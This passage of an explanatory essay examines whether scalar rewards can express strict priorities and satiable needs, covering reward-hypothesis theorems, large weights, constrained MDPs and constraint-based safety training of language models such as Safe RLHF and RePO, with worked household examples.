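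David Abel and several co-authors studied goals of this kind in 2021. According to Abel and Ho, the team divided policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones and asked whether there is always a Markov reward that gives the acceptable ones higher values. They proved that, in any finite decision process, some divisions have no such reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* traces failures like the one in the table to the fifth axiom, because the value of fetching food in the evening depends on what happened in the morning. If the evening state also records the morning's errand, the engineer can solve the problem by giving one point for whichever item is still missing.

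### Objectives that reduce to a weighted sum

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, do not allow this repair. They keep the states, actions, environment and discount fixed, and ask when a single Markov reward can rank all policies in the same way as a goal with several objectives. Let J₁, J₂ and so on be a policy's expected returns on each objective. They prove that such a reward exists only if the goal ranks policies by some weighted sum

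w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + … + wₖJₖ

They compare this with the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem that, under certain assumptions, a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Four common goals pass the test only in special cases.

| Goal | How it ranks policies | When a single reward can match it |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic | By J₁, and by the next objective only if they tie | If all the objectives that distinguish between policies rank them in the same order or in exactly opposite orders |
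| Max-min | By the lowest of the expected returns | If the same objective is lowest under every policy |
| Counting thresholds | By how many expected returns reach their thresholds | If the choice of policy never affects whether a threshold is met |
| One threshold, then another objective | By J₁ below the threshold, and by J₂ once both policies reach it | If J₁ and J₂ rank policies alike, or no policy exceeds the threshold, or every policy reaches it |

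The last goal is very nearly a thresholded lexicographic ordering of averages.

A coin toss shows why no single reward can express max-min. Suppose the household must decide on Monday to spend all its money on water or all of it on food. The expected scores for water and food are (1, 0) or (0, 1), so the lower score is 0 either way. If the household tosses a coin to decide, both expected scores are 0.5, so the toss ranks higher than either choice under max-min. Under any single reward, the expected return from the toss is halfway between the expected returns from the two choices, so it cannot be higher than both.

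But once the coin has landed, the household will go either thirsty or hungry. Someone who cares about the week the household actually has should take the lower score within each possible week and then average, which gives 0 for all three policies. A Markov reward can express this objective if the state includes the totals of water and food. Skalse and Abate's result therefore rules out a single reward that balances averages across possible weeks, but not one that expresses non-substitutable needs within a week. Similarly, a Markov reward can express the probability of having enough water, but generally not the requirement that the household have enough water on average.

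Adding totals to the state does not help a reward express strict priority. Because policies can randomise, the probability of having enough water can take any value in a range. In general, policies with the same probability of enough water can still differ in the films they provide. Each probability then needs its own interval of scores, so Debreu's argument about litres of water also applies to probabilities.

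Skalse and Abate also consider modal tasks, which depend on what a program could have done as well as on what it did. One example is an instruction to always be able to return to the starting state. Amartya Sen's capabilities have a similar form, because they concern what people are able to do and be. Skalse and Abate prove that Markov rewards typically cannot express modal tasks either.

*The Reward Hypothesis is False* covers the same three kinds of task, multi-objective, risk-averse and modal, and concludes that they disprove Sutton's hypothesis. Whether they do depends on what counts as a goal. Bowling and his co-authors treat the axioms as conditions under which the hypothesis holds, so a goal that violates them shows where the hypothesis stops applying. Neither paper offers an engineer who has been asked to put water strictly first a scalar reward that ranks every option correctly.

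### One outcome that nothing can offset

If one number is too few for strict priority, how many does it take? Hausner's theorem allows vectors of any length. Shakerinava and colleagues show that two numbers are enough when there is a single disastrous outcome, such as running out of water. Their axiom, Safety First, requires any gamble with some chance of the disaster to be worse than every gamble with none. Formally, if p and q are safe gambles and ε is greater than 0,

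a chance ε of disaster, and otherwise p, is worse than q.

They keep the continuity axiom for gambles between safe outcomes and drop it only for gambles that involve the disaster. A safe outcome with ordinary utility v then has the vector (0, v), and the disaster has (−1, 0). A gamble's first number is minus its probability of disaster.

To extend this to sequences of events, they add an axiom of memorylessness. Each event either leaves preferences about the future unchanged or makes the future irrelevant. Suppose the events after e have the expected vector (u₁, u₂). If e does not end the sequence, the vector for e and everything after it is

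(u₁, (1 + u₁)r(e) + γ(e)u₂)

where r(e) is an ordinary reward and γ(e) is a positive multiplier, like a discount. A safe event that ends the sequence has the vector (0, r(e)). An unsafe event has (−1, 0), and nothing after it counts.

Suppose the household watches a film worth 2 points on Monday. On Tuesday there is a 10 percent chance that a pipe bursts and it runs out of water. Otherwise it watches a film worth 3 points, and the sequence ends. The vector for Tuesday is

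0.9 × (0, 3) + 0.1 × (−1, 0) = (−0.1, 2.7).

With γ = 1, the vector from Monday onwards is (−0.1, 0.9 × 2 + 2.7), or (−0.1, 4.5). This is correct because the household has a 90 percent chance of a safe sequence worth 5 points. Adding up film scores in the usual way would give 4.7, since Monday's film would count even if the pipe burst on Tuesday. The factor 1 + u₁, the probability that the future is safe, removes the extra 0.2.

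The two-number version treats every way of running out as equally bad, so it cannot rank being one litre short above being 50 litres short, a difference a household might well care about. Shakerinava and colleagues also prove a version with any number of levels. In that version, the vector for an event followed by its future is a reward vector plus a matrix multiplied by the vector for the future. Higher-priority numbers can affect lower-priority ones through this matrix, but not the reverse.

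A program with such a reward has to keep track of two quantities. In the paper's illustration, the program has four moves and can go left or right, and some moves carry a 10 percent risk of disaster. From one state it goes left because that is safer, even though there is a high reward on the right. From another, both directions are equally safe, so it goes right for the reward.

In other ways lexicographic rewards behave much like scalar ones. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, in a finite environment, some policy is best from every starting state and always takes the same action in the same state. Scalar rewards have this property too, whereas a constrained MDP may require a policy that randomises. The existence of a simple best policy therefore does not depend on continuity.

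The theorem assumes that every level of the reward is discounted, at least slightly. The equation for a single disaster does not discount the first number, so the theorem as stated does not cover it. Discounting that number would make a burst pipe next week less serious than one today, which is not what Safety First requires. A household that plans one week at a time does not need the discount. If the state includes the day, the program can find the best action in each state on Sunday, then on Saturday, and so on back to Monday. It compares vectors lexicographically at every step and never needs to choose at random.

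### Ranking gambles, ranking policies and finding the best one

Claims that a scalar reward can or cannot express a goal are hard to compare because researchers use different tests. Bowling and his co-authors, like Shakerinava and colleagues, require the reward to rank every gamble over histories correctly, so that it is correct in any environment. Skalse and Abate require it to rank every policy correctly in one environment. It is much easier to find a reward that only has to make the right policy score highest in one environment, even if it ranks the other policies wrongly.

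Almost any goal passes this last test. If the best policy always takes the same action in the same state, the engineer can give the program one point whenever it takes that action and nothing otherwise. Skalse and Abate call the problem "rather trivial" under this definition. Strict priority also passes whenever it has a best policy of this kind.

| Goal | Ranks all gambles? | Ranks all policies in one environment? | Picks out the best policy there? |
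|---|---|---|---|
| Satiable need | Yes | Yes, if the state records the shortfall | Yes, if the state records the shortfall |
| Non-substitutable needs within each week | Yes | Yes, if the state records the totals | Yes, if the state records the totals |
| Needs balanced by their averages (max-min) | No, it violates independence | Only if the same average is always lowest | Not if the only best policy randomises |
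| Strict priority | No, it violates continuity | Only in special cases | Yes, if the best policy is deterministic |

The reward for matching the best policy has two serious drawbacks. The engineer has to know the best policy already, which leaves the program nothing to discover. The reward also gives poor guidance to an imperfect program, because a program whose only mistake is leaving the water tank empty can score as much as one whose only mistake is missing a film. Skalse and Abate prefer to test the whole ranking of policies for this reason. In robotics, for instance, finding the best policy is typically not feasible, so the reward has to rank the imperfect policies that training produces.

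Abel and Ho use an analogy with language, in which rewards are the form of a goal and the preferences they produce between policies are its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions have the same meaning if they rank policies in the same order. On this view, the reward for matching the water-first policy does not mean "water comes first", although it leads to the same behaviour in a program that learns it perfectly.

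Abel and Ho list lexicographic, constrained and satisficing goals as more expressive than a Markov reward. A satisficing goal accepts any result that is good enough, which sounds like a satiable need. Skalse and Abate's results support Abel and Ho's claim about satisficing goals when "good enough" refers to a policy's average return, but when it refers to the meals a household has eaten, a reward that depends on hunger can express the goal.

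Shakerinava and colleagues concede that their test may be stricter than an engineer needs. If the environment is known and never changes, a simpler scalar reward may be enough for a particular task. Suppose every policy open to the household carries either no risk of running out of water or a risk of at least 1 percent. A penalty of 1,000 points for running out then lowers the average reward of any risky policy by at least 10 points, more than the 9 points the films are worth. If a plumber later installs a valve that makes the same films available at a risk of 0.1 percent, the penalty lowers the average reward by only 1 point, and the program accepts the risk.

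## Can a very large weight imitate strict priority?

The 1,000-point penalty for running out of water worked until the plumber installed the valve, and a larger penalty would have kept working. As long as the household has a finite set of options, a large enough finite weight on water gives the same ranking as strict priority.

### How large is large enough?

Let H be an option's score on the higher criterion and L its score on the lower one. The engineer ranks options by

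W × H + L

and wants any advantage in H to be decisive. Suppose option x beats option y on H. If δ is the smallest non-zero difference in H between any two options, x gains at least Wδ points from the higher criterion. If R is the range of L, from the worst option to the best, x loses at most R points on the lower criterion. So x always comes out ahead if

W > R/δ.

When two options tie on H, the first term is the same for both and L decides.

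Suppose H is the share of its 100 litres that the household gets, and films can add at most 100 points. If the meter shows tenths of a litre, δ is 0.001 and W must exceed 100,000. If it shows tenths of a millilitre, δ is 0.000001 and W must exceed 100 million. In the plumber example, the penalty had to exceed 9/0.01 = 900 before the valve and 9/0.001 = 9,000 after it.

The bound is set for the worst case, in which the smallest advantage in water comes with the largest loss of films. If no pair of options combines the two, a smaller weight is enough.

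In *A column-generation approach for an electricity technician routing and scheduling problem*, Bangerter, Schindl and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to repair teams at the French electricity company EDF. Each day's plan should first complete as many minutes of work as possible and then keep costs down. They calculate the largest possible cost difference between two plans by assuming that every team drives all day on the roads that cost most per minute. To set the weight on working time, they divide this difference by the smallest amount by which total working time can change, and add 1. If the largest cost difference were 6,000 euros and every job lasted a multiple of 5 minutes, a weight of 1,201 euros per minute would be enough.

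### Equivalent weights in goal programming

Goal programming is a branch of optimisation in which planners set targets and try to keep the shortfalls small. FICO's *Goal Programming* describes two versions. In the "pre-emptive" version, each goal is infinitely more important than the next. In the "Archimedean" version, the planner gives each shortfall a weight. The pre-emptive version closely resembles a thresholded lexicographic ordering, because a target makes a goal satiable.

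Sherali's *Equivalent weights for lexicographic multi-objective programs* (1982) and Sherali and Soyster's *Preemptive and nonpreemptive multi-objective programming* (1983) studied when the weighted and strict-priority versions of a problem have the same solutions. Ignizio and Thomas's *An enhanced conversion scheme for lexicographic, multiobjective integer programs* (1984) improved the method. In a linear programme, large enough weights always exist, even though amounts vary continuously and there is no smallest difference δ. If the programme has a single best solution, it lies at one of the finitely many corners of the set of possible options. This does not contradict Debreu's proof, because the weights only have to pick out the best solution, not rank all the others.

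For example, suppose a household buys only water, at 10 cents a litre, and films, at 2 dollars an hour. It gets W points per litre up to 100 litres and 1 point per hour of films. A dollar buys 10 litres or half an hour, so if W is above 0.05, the household buys water up to 100 litres before any films, whatever its budget. But with W = 0.06, 80 litres and two hours still score higher than 90 litres and one hour, whereas strict priority would rank the 90 litres higher. The household buys water first only because films are expensive. If their price fell to 1 cent an hour, W would have to exceed 10 for the household to keep buying water first.

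Weights in the earlier work also depended on limits such as the budget. Sugishita and Carvalho (2025), in *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems*, prove a bound that holds for every budget at once. When all the coefficients are whole numbers, it is enough to have

W ≥ 3 × Δ × C.

Here Δ is the largest absolute determinant of any square submatrix of the constraint coefficients, and C is the largest sum of the absolute values of the coefficients in any one objective. At the original prices, Δ is 20 and C is 1, so a weight of 60 is safe for any budget, though any weight above 0.05 would work.

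The largest weight grows exponentially with the number of goals. *Exact Lexicographic Scheduling and Approximate Rescheduling* (2018) gives the standard weights for m ranked goals as Bᵐ⁻¹, Bᵐ⁻², and so on down to 1, where B is a large constant. Some airlines build crew schedules by satisfying the most senior person's wishes first, then the next person's. With 50 people and B = 100, the first weight would be 10⁹⁸. Bangerter and colleagues report that researchers working on this problem rejected weights because no computer could handle them in realistic cases. The value of B that guarantees strict priority can again be much larger than needed, since B = 2 was enough in the scheduling problems that the 2018 paper solved.

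### What can upset a sufficient weight

A weight that is large enough today can fail when new options differ by smaller amounts of water, as happened when the household switched to a finer meter. If policies can randomise, the chance of having enough water can differ between them by arbitrarily small amounts, so no finite weight ranks all policies correctly.

The total reward from the lower-priority need may also have no limit. If a program earns a point for films every day forever, those points can eventually outweigh any fixed penalty. Discounting caps the total at 100 points with γ = 0.99 and 1,000 with γ = 0.999. An engineer who raises γ from 0.99 to 0.999 so that later rewards count for more therefore has to multiply the weight on water by ten.

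But discounting also shrinks the penalty for a later shortage. With γ = 0.9, a penalty of 100,000 points for running out of water in 100 days counts for only about 2.7 points today, so three points' worth of films this evening would outweigh it. Strict priority would still put preventing the shortage ahead of the films.

Learning programs have to estimate how much water each policy will provide, and the weight multiplies any error. Suppose two policies tie on water, but the program overestimates one of them by 0.0005. With a weight of 100,000, the error adds 50 points to that policy's score, so the program may give up 49 points' worth of films without gaining any water. To keep the loss below one point, the program would have to keep the error below 0.00001, a hundredth of the smallest difference in water that matters. A larger weight makes the problem worse. Comparing the estimates lexicographically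 does not solve it unless the engineer allows some slack.

Very large weights also cause numerical problems. The manual for Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, advises against weights above a million. Of the two weights calculated above, 100,000 is within this limit and 100 million is not. Making the lower weight tiny instead may not help, because the software can treat its contribution as zero, as the *Cardinal Optimizer (COPT) User Guide* (2022) also warns. Neural networks often store numbers with only about seven significant digits, so a score of 100,000,003 becomes 100,000,000, losing the three points for films. *Linear lexicographic optimization and preferential bidding system* (2022) describes a method that uses infinitesimal weights instead, much like Rizza's utilities, but reports tests on only four examples.

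Bangerter and colleagues measured how much a large weight hurts performance in practice. They ran the same algorithm both with a weight and in two steps, first maximizing working time and then minimizing cost at that working time. Each run had a five-minute limit. The table shows how often each approach matched the best plan that any method in the comparison found.

| Jobs per day | Problems | Best plan found with a weight | Best plan found in two steps |
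|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 12 | 14 |
| 100 | 20 | 9 | 11 |
| 150 | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| 200 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The two-step approach did better except on the largest problems, of which there were only five. When Gurobi solved a simpler formulation directly, the large weight did better, finding the best plan for 18 of the 20 smallest problems, while the two-step approach found it for 15. So how well a large weight works depends heavily on the algorithm. These are planning problems with known data, and a program that learns from experience could behave differently.

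### Small shortfalls for sale

A weight below R/δ protects the household from large shortfalls but not from small ones. If films can add up to 100 points and the weight on water is 10,000, no amount of films makes up for losing more than

100/10,000 = 0.01

of the household's water, or one litre. But half a litre costs only 50 points, so the household will give it up for 51 points' worth of films. If it gets the same offer every week, it will go without 26 litres over a year.

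This resembles strict priority with one litre of slack, except that slack lets the household give up nearly a litre for five minutes of films, whereas the weight requires a gain in proportion to the loss.

### Plans that no weights select

Some balanced plans never have the highest weighted sum, whatever the weights. The three plans that Vamplew and his co-authors' argument covers are one case, but the same thing can happen with a whole curve of plans. Suppose the household becomes more efficient the more it specialises in fetching either water or food, so that its best possible scores satisfy

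√water + √food = 10.

On a graph with water on the horizontal axis and food on the vertical axis, this curve bows towards the origin. The table lists five plans on the curve.

| Plan | Water | Food | Equal weights | Water counts double | Food counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| B | 64 | 4 | 68 | 132 | 72 |
| C | 25 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 75 |
| D | 4 | 64 | 68 | 72 | 132 |
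| E | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Either A or E always has the highest weighted score. Every other plan on the curve has water and food scores that add up to less than 100, so its weighted score is less than 100 times the larger weight, which is exactly what A or E scores. A household that needs both water and food would choose C, but no choice of weights gives C the highest score.

Strict priority for water with no threshold selects A, so a weight can imitate it here. With a threshold of 25 for water, the thresholded ordering selects C. A single number can do the same if the engineer caps water before applying the weight:

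W × min(water, 25) + food.

Any W above 3 then makes C the best plan on the whole curve. The weighted sum failed because it kept rewarding surplus water, so the engineer has to account for satiability before choosing a weight.

### A checklist that rewards failure

A large weight should imitate strict priority most easily when the criteria are yes-or-no, because scores that differ must differ by at least one whole item. *EvoIdeator* (2026), by researchers at Huawei and Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, shows that an encoding of priority can still go wrong. The project trains a small language model to write research proposals, and a second model judges each proposal on nine items. The five primary items concern scientific quality, such as whether the idea is feasible and whether the method can test it. The four secondary items are layout, writing, innovation and length.

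The paper calls its reward lexicographic and says that a proposal must satisfy the primary items before the secondary ones count. If a proposal meets p primary and s secondary items, the printed formula gives it

p points if p is at least 4, and p + s points otherwise.

| Primary items met | Secondary items met | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 |

A proposal that fails two primary items can therefore score 7, while a perfect one scores 5. If the model corrects one of the two failures, its reward drops from 7 to 4. The formula leaves out the secondary items when at most one primary item fails, to keep the model focused on the primary ones, but this also removes up to four points.

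The bound from the start of this section gives a correction. The secondary items have a range of 4 and the smallest difference in primary items is 1, so each primary item needs a weight above 4. With 5p + s, three primary and four secondary items score 19, four primary items alone score 20, and a perfect proposal scores 29. To keep ignoring secondary items near the top, as originally intended, the designers could instead add 4 points whenever p is at least 4.

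After training, the model's revised proposals met an average of 3.17 primary items in tests, up from 2.68 before training. But its first drafts met only 1.45 on average, so most must have met fewer than four. If the judge in training was about as strict as the one in testing, the printed formula would have scored most first drafts by how many of the nine items they met, with no priority for any item.

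The paper presents the model's weaker results on innovation and length as an expected effect of putting scientific quality first. A plain count would not have this effect, since it gives length as many points as feasibility. The experiments compare versions with and without training and written feedback, but not different reward formulas, so they cannot show whether ranking the items helped.

### The case for weights

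An engineer can give a weighted sum to any standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A small improvement in either objective raises the score, so the program gets useful guidance from the beginning. *Multi-objective Optimization* (2023) notes that if all the weights are positive, the solution with the highest score is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other option improves one objective without making another worse.

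Weights can also be easier to change than their critics suggest. Vamplew and his co-authors objected that a program that receives only a total must relearn when priorities change. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel, 2026) describes a method that stores the parts of the reward separately and trains one program on many weightings of the same experience. In one set of experiments, on 23 simulated control tasks, multiplying the parts by random factors between 0.25 and 4 improved performance on the original objective by about 10 percent. The programs could also switch to related objectives without further training. But a factor of 4 is far below 100,000, so these results do not show that the method would work with weights large enough to imitate strict priority.

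Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LPPG-RL*, object that engineers have to set extreme weights by hand and still have no guarantee that the program will respect the priorities. Their lexicographic method completed every task in a simulated navigation problem, while its rivals did not. Those rivals were also lexicographic methods, so the comparison does not show how well a carefully chosen weight would have done.

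A weight also lets people inspect the rate of exchange it implies. Someone who thinks the household is accepting too much risk for an extra hour of films can ask for a larger penalty. But a weight that an engineer calculates only to enforce a ranking is poor evidence of anyone's values. The 1,201 euros per minute in the repair example came from wages and road costs, not from what a minute of repairs is worth to customers.

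An engineer who does not know the right weight can look for it by trial and error. *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (2023) proves that, with two objectives, raising the weight on one never makes the best solution worse on that objective. So the engineer can keep doubling the weight on water until the household has enough, as long as the program finds the best solution each time. But on the sagging curve, raising the weight moves the household directly from having no water to having no food.

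## What do constraints offer in place of weights?

Instead of searching for a weight that gives the household enough food, an engineer can simply require enough food. This is the idea behind the constrained MDP, in which a program maximises one return while others must reach set levels. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, writes the problem as

maximise V₀(π), subject to V₁(π) ≥ θ₁, …, Vₙ(π) ≥ θₙ

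Here π is a policy, V₀ is its expected return on the main objective, and V₁ to Vₙ are its expected returns on the other objectives, which have thresholds θ₁ to θₙ.

Constraints suit satiable needs. A policy that falls short on a need is ruled out, however good it is in other ways, and exceeding the threshold brings no further benefit. If each need has its own constraint, extra water can't make up for missing food. The least-cost diet problem had the same form, except that the choice was between amounts of food instead of policies. The engineer still has to choose the thresholds, but doesn't have to decide how much leisure is worth a given amount of food.

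### Hungry half the time

Suppose a household decides every morning whether to rest or work. Resting gives it 10 hours of leisure and no food, while working gives it four meals and no leisure. It needs an average of at least two meals a day. If it works with probability p, it gets an average of 4p meals and 10(1 − p) hours of leisure a day. The constraint requires p to be at least one half, and working more often than that only reduces leisure. The best policy is therefore to toss a fair coin every morning, which gives an average of two meals and five hours of leisure a day.

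No weight on food can replace the constraint, because none makes the equal mixture the only best choice. With a weight of w, resting scores 10 and working scores 4w, so they tie when w is 2.5. With a lower weight the household always rests and never eats, and with a higher one it always works. At exactly 2.5, every mixture scores 10, including never working. Capping the food score, which made a balanced plan win in the previous section, does not help here because the cap would apply to each day's meals, while the constraint applies to their average.

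Other problems raise the same difficulty. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two areas, and shows that no fixed combination of rewards guarantees that the robot will learn to do this. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that constrained MDPs belong to a wider class of goals that no fixed reward for states and actions can express.

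But a household that follows the best policy goes without food on half its days. On any morning, it has a one in eight chance of getting no food for the next three days. It could even toss a single coin at the start, then either work every day or rest every day. The expected number of meals is still two a day, so the constraint allows a policy with a 50 percent chance of starvation.

Hamidi and Deacon give an animal's goal of foraging half the time as an example of a goal that no scalar reward can represent. As with their survival budget, the claim holds for limits on averages but not for limits on what the animal actually eats.

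### Averages, weeks and days

An engineer can require that the household have enough food every day, enough in every possible week, or only a small chance of a short week, rather than enough on average. A week's food is 14 meals, which take four days of work. In the table's example, food does not keep from one week to the next.

| Requirement | Policy with the most leisure | Average leisure a week |
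|---|---|---|
| At least two meals a day on average | Work on half the days | 35 hours |
| At most a 5 percent chance of a week with fewer than 14 meals | Work four days in 95 percent of weeks and not at all in the rest | 32 hours |
| At least 14 meals in every week | Work four days a week | 30 hours |
| At least two meals produced every day | Work every day | 0 hours |

With a coin toss every morning, half of all weeks fall short. Under a limit on the probability of a shortfall, a week with 12 meals counts as no better than a week with none. If a week is certain to fall short, the household might as well rest throughout, much as a planner who only counts the people below a poverty line has no reason to help the poorest. Limiting the average number of missing meals would avoid this.

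The daily requirement reduces leisure only because the household has to produce its food on the day it eats it. If meals keep overnight, the household can work every other day, save two meals for the next day, eat enough every day, and average five hours of leisure a day.

A scalar reward can also enforce the weekly requirement if the state includes running totals. Resting all week gains 40 hours over working four days, so a penalty of more than 40 points for each short week is enough. In this example, a penalty can replace every constraint except the limits on averages and probabilities.

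### A price that adjusts itself

Engineers usually solve constrained problems by turning the constraint back into a weight, but one that changes as the program learns. They combine leisure and food in a formula called the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = leisure(π) + λ × (meals(π) − 2)

The weight λ is the multiplier, and the method has four steps.

1. Start with a multiplier of zero.
2. Find the policy with the highest L for the present multiplier. This is an ordinary problem with a scalar reward.
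3. Raise the multiplier if the policy provides fewer than two meals, and lower it, though never below zero, if the policy provides more.
4. Go back to step 2.

Suppose that every evening the household subtracts the number of meals it got that day from two and adds half the result to the multiplier λ. A day of rest then raises λ by 1, and a day of work lowers it by 1.

| Day | Multiplier in the morning | Better action | Meals | Multiplier in the evening |
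|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Rest | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | Rest | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | Rest | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | Work | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | Rest | 0 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | Work | 4 | 2 |

After the first few days, the household alternates between work and rest, and the multiplier averages 2.5 hours of leisure per meal. Nobody had to choose this exchange rate, because it follows from a day's work taking 10 hours and producing four meals. If a day's work produced five meals, the rate would settle around 2. The half cent that one more gram of protein added to the cost of the cheapest diet was the same kind of rate.

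The right multiplier also shows how well the best policy does. For a given λ, resting scores 10 − 2λ and working scores 2λ. The higher of these two scores is lowest when λ is 2.5, where both equal 5. This is also the most leisure the household can have while meeting the constraint. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain et al., 2019) proves that this lowest score equals the best value achievable under the constraints if some policy meets every constraint with room to spare.

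The Lagrange multiplier alone is not enough to find the policy, because at 2.5 always resting and always working score as well as the right mixture. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) notes the same difficulty. Szepesvári compares it to rock-paper-scissors. Every strategy does equally well on average against an opponent who plays at random, but only random play leaves the opponent nothing to exploit.

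Freezing the multiplier does not produce the mixture either. At 2 the household would rest forever, and at 3 it would work forever. Szepesvári simulated a similar problem with one state and two actions and found that only the quantity he updated more slowly settled. He adds that nearly all papers that use two update speeds update the multiplier more slowly, which leaves the policy swinging between extremes.

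Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore keep updating the multiplier while the program is in use, and treat it as part of the state. They prove that the long-run average then meets every constraint with probability one, so the household can't starve because of a single coin toss. The average return on the main objective is within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where η is the size of the updates and B is the largest difference between a day's food and the threshold. Here η is 0.5 and B is 2, so the household averages at least four hours of leisure.

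The multiplier in this scheme is a running record of missed meals, much like the hunger in Keramati and Gutkin's model. A constraint on an average thus leads to a reward that depends on how hungry the household is. But the guarantee covers only the long run, and the household in the table still goes hungry for its first three days.

### Coin tosses, luck and reversed choices

Constrained MDPs often require policies that randomise, though sometimes only a little. *Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation of Multiple Markov Sources Under Constraints* (2024) proves that, for a remote-estimation problem with one constraint, the best policy randomises between at most two deterministic policies. Szepesvári points out that people may still not accept a machine that decides at random, because its decisions are hard to explain or reproduce.

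An engineer can check whether any policy meets the constraints by solving a linear programme, provided that policies can randomise and there is a single discount factor. If policies can't randomise, the check is NP-hard, because it includes as a special case the problem of finding a route that visits every town once and returns to the start.

The best policy can also depend on where the program might have started. Suppose each day is a separate run. On half of all mornings, chosen at random, a friend brings four meals and the household can rest. On the others, it must choose between work and rest as before. The friend already supplies an average of two meals a day, so the best policy is never to work, and the household eats nothing whenever the friend stays away. If the friend never came, it would work on half its days. So what the household should do on a morning without food depends on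 how likely the friend was to bring some. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) also notes this dependence on the starting state.

A constraint on an average also violates the independence axiom, because mixing in a safe option can reverse a preference. The household prefers the fair mixture of work and rest to always resting, because always resting provides no food. In a second case, a coin toss comes first, and the household will always work if the coin lands tails.

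| Plan if the coin lands heads | Average meals | Average leisure | Meets the constraint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rest | 2 | 5 hours | Yes |
| Work half the time | 3 | 2.5 hours | Yes |

Both plans now meet the constraint, so the household prefers the one with more leisure, and plans to always rest if the coin lands heads. But if the coin does land heads and the household reconsiders, it will prefer the mixture again. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* gives a similar example and shows that constrained goals can also violate continuity. Shakerinava and colleagues say the failure of independence is why constrained MDPs, unlike lexicographic rewards, can require randomised policies.

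Such reversals are reasonable when the average matters. If a factory has to keep its yearly emissions below a limit, lower emissions in one month allow higher emissions in another. Reversals make much less sense for food, because a hungry household isn't fed by the meals it would have had if things had turned out differently.

### When no policy meets every need

The definition of a constrained MDP gives no guidance if no policy meets all the constraints. In Szepesvári's formulation, the penalty for violating any constraint is infinite, so if the constraint is an average of at least two meals a day, 1.9 is as bad as none.

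A very strict threshold makes it more likely that no option satisfies the constraint. Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate the choice of threshold with a traveller who can take a short path through a danger zone or a longer path around it. A constraint that allows no danger leads to the same detour as strict priority for safety. But if every path crossed the danger zone, the constraint would rule out all of them, while strict priority would still select the path with the least danger.

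As defenders of constraints can reply, the engineer can add a fallback order for such cases. But to choose that order, the engineer has to answer the question that using constraints had avoided. Suppose the original household has only 40 dollars and needs 100 litres of water at 10 cents a litre and 40 meals at 1 dollar each.

| Fallback | Water | Meals |
|---|---|---|
| Water first | 100 litres | 30 |
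| Food first | 0 litres | 40 |
| The same share of each need | 80 litres | 32 |

The first fallback gives water strict priority over food until the water threshold is met. If the household then compares films, the complete rule is a thresholded lexicographic ordering, and the constraints add nothing. The last fallback maximises the level of whichever need is less well met.

If the engineer specifies no fallback, the Lagrangian method still produces one, because it keeps running. With both needs unmet, both multipliers rise without limit, and films soon stop affecting the result. If the two multipliers have the same step size, the method in effect minimises the sum of the squared shortfalls, whose sizes depend on the units. The household ends up with an average of about 99 litres and 30 meals a week if the engineer measures water in litres, but about 1 litre and 40 meals if the engineer measures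 it in hundreds of litres. While the program is still learning, the engineer may not notice that the two needs can't be met together, because a multiplier also rises when a good policy exists but the program has not found it yet.

A fallback that ranks needs can also bring back the swamping problem. Suppose the household requires a 99.9 percent chance of having water, but can reach at most 99.8 percent. If the fallback puts water first, any reduction in the risk of going without it outweighs every other good. With a threshold of 99.7 percent, the household could have met the requirement and spent the rest of its money on other things.

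So constraints work best where shortages are rare and the thresholds are comfortably within reach.

### Constraints in language-model training

Developers usually train language models, which are programs that write text, partly on people's judgements of their answers. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that score well. In 2023 Dai and colleagues proposed Safe RLHF, which adds a cost model that scores how harmful each answer is. As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) sets it out, the language model maximises

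expected helpfulness, subject to expected harm ≤ d

where d is a threshold that the developer chooses. A multiplier on harm adjusts during training, as in the food example.

Because this constraint applies to an average, it has the same weakness as the coin toss. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call the problem "safety compensation". They count an answer as safe if its cost is zero or less. If a model gives two answers with costs of −10 and 5, the average is −2.5 and the model meets the constraint, although the second answer is unsafe. In one experiment, they started with a model whose average cost was already below the threshold, although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Further training with the average constraint did not make it safer.

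Their method, RePO, replaces each cost c with max(c, 0), so an especially harmless answer can't offset a harmful one. This makes safety satiable within each answer, just as capping water made it satiable within each week. The table compares RePO with Safe RLHF on two models. OpenAI's GPT-4 judged safety separately on a partly different set of questions.

| Model | Training | Average cost | Safe answers according to the cost model | Safe answers according to GPT-4 |
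|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Before | 6.24 | 44% | 24% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 91% | 51% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96% | 72% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Before | 7.51 | 42% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 77% | 46% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91% | 69% |

RePO also scored higher than Safe RLHF on helpfulness for both models. The cost model's figures probably make both methods look better than they are, because it also guided the training. GPT-4 still rated more than a quarter of the answers unsafe after RePO.

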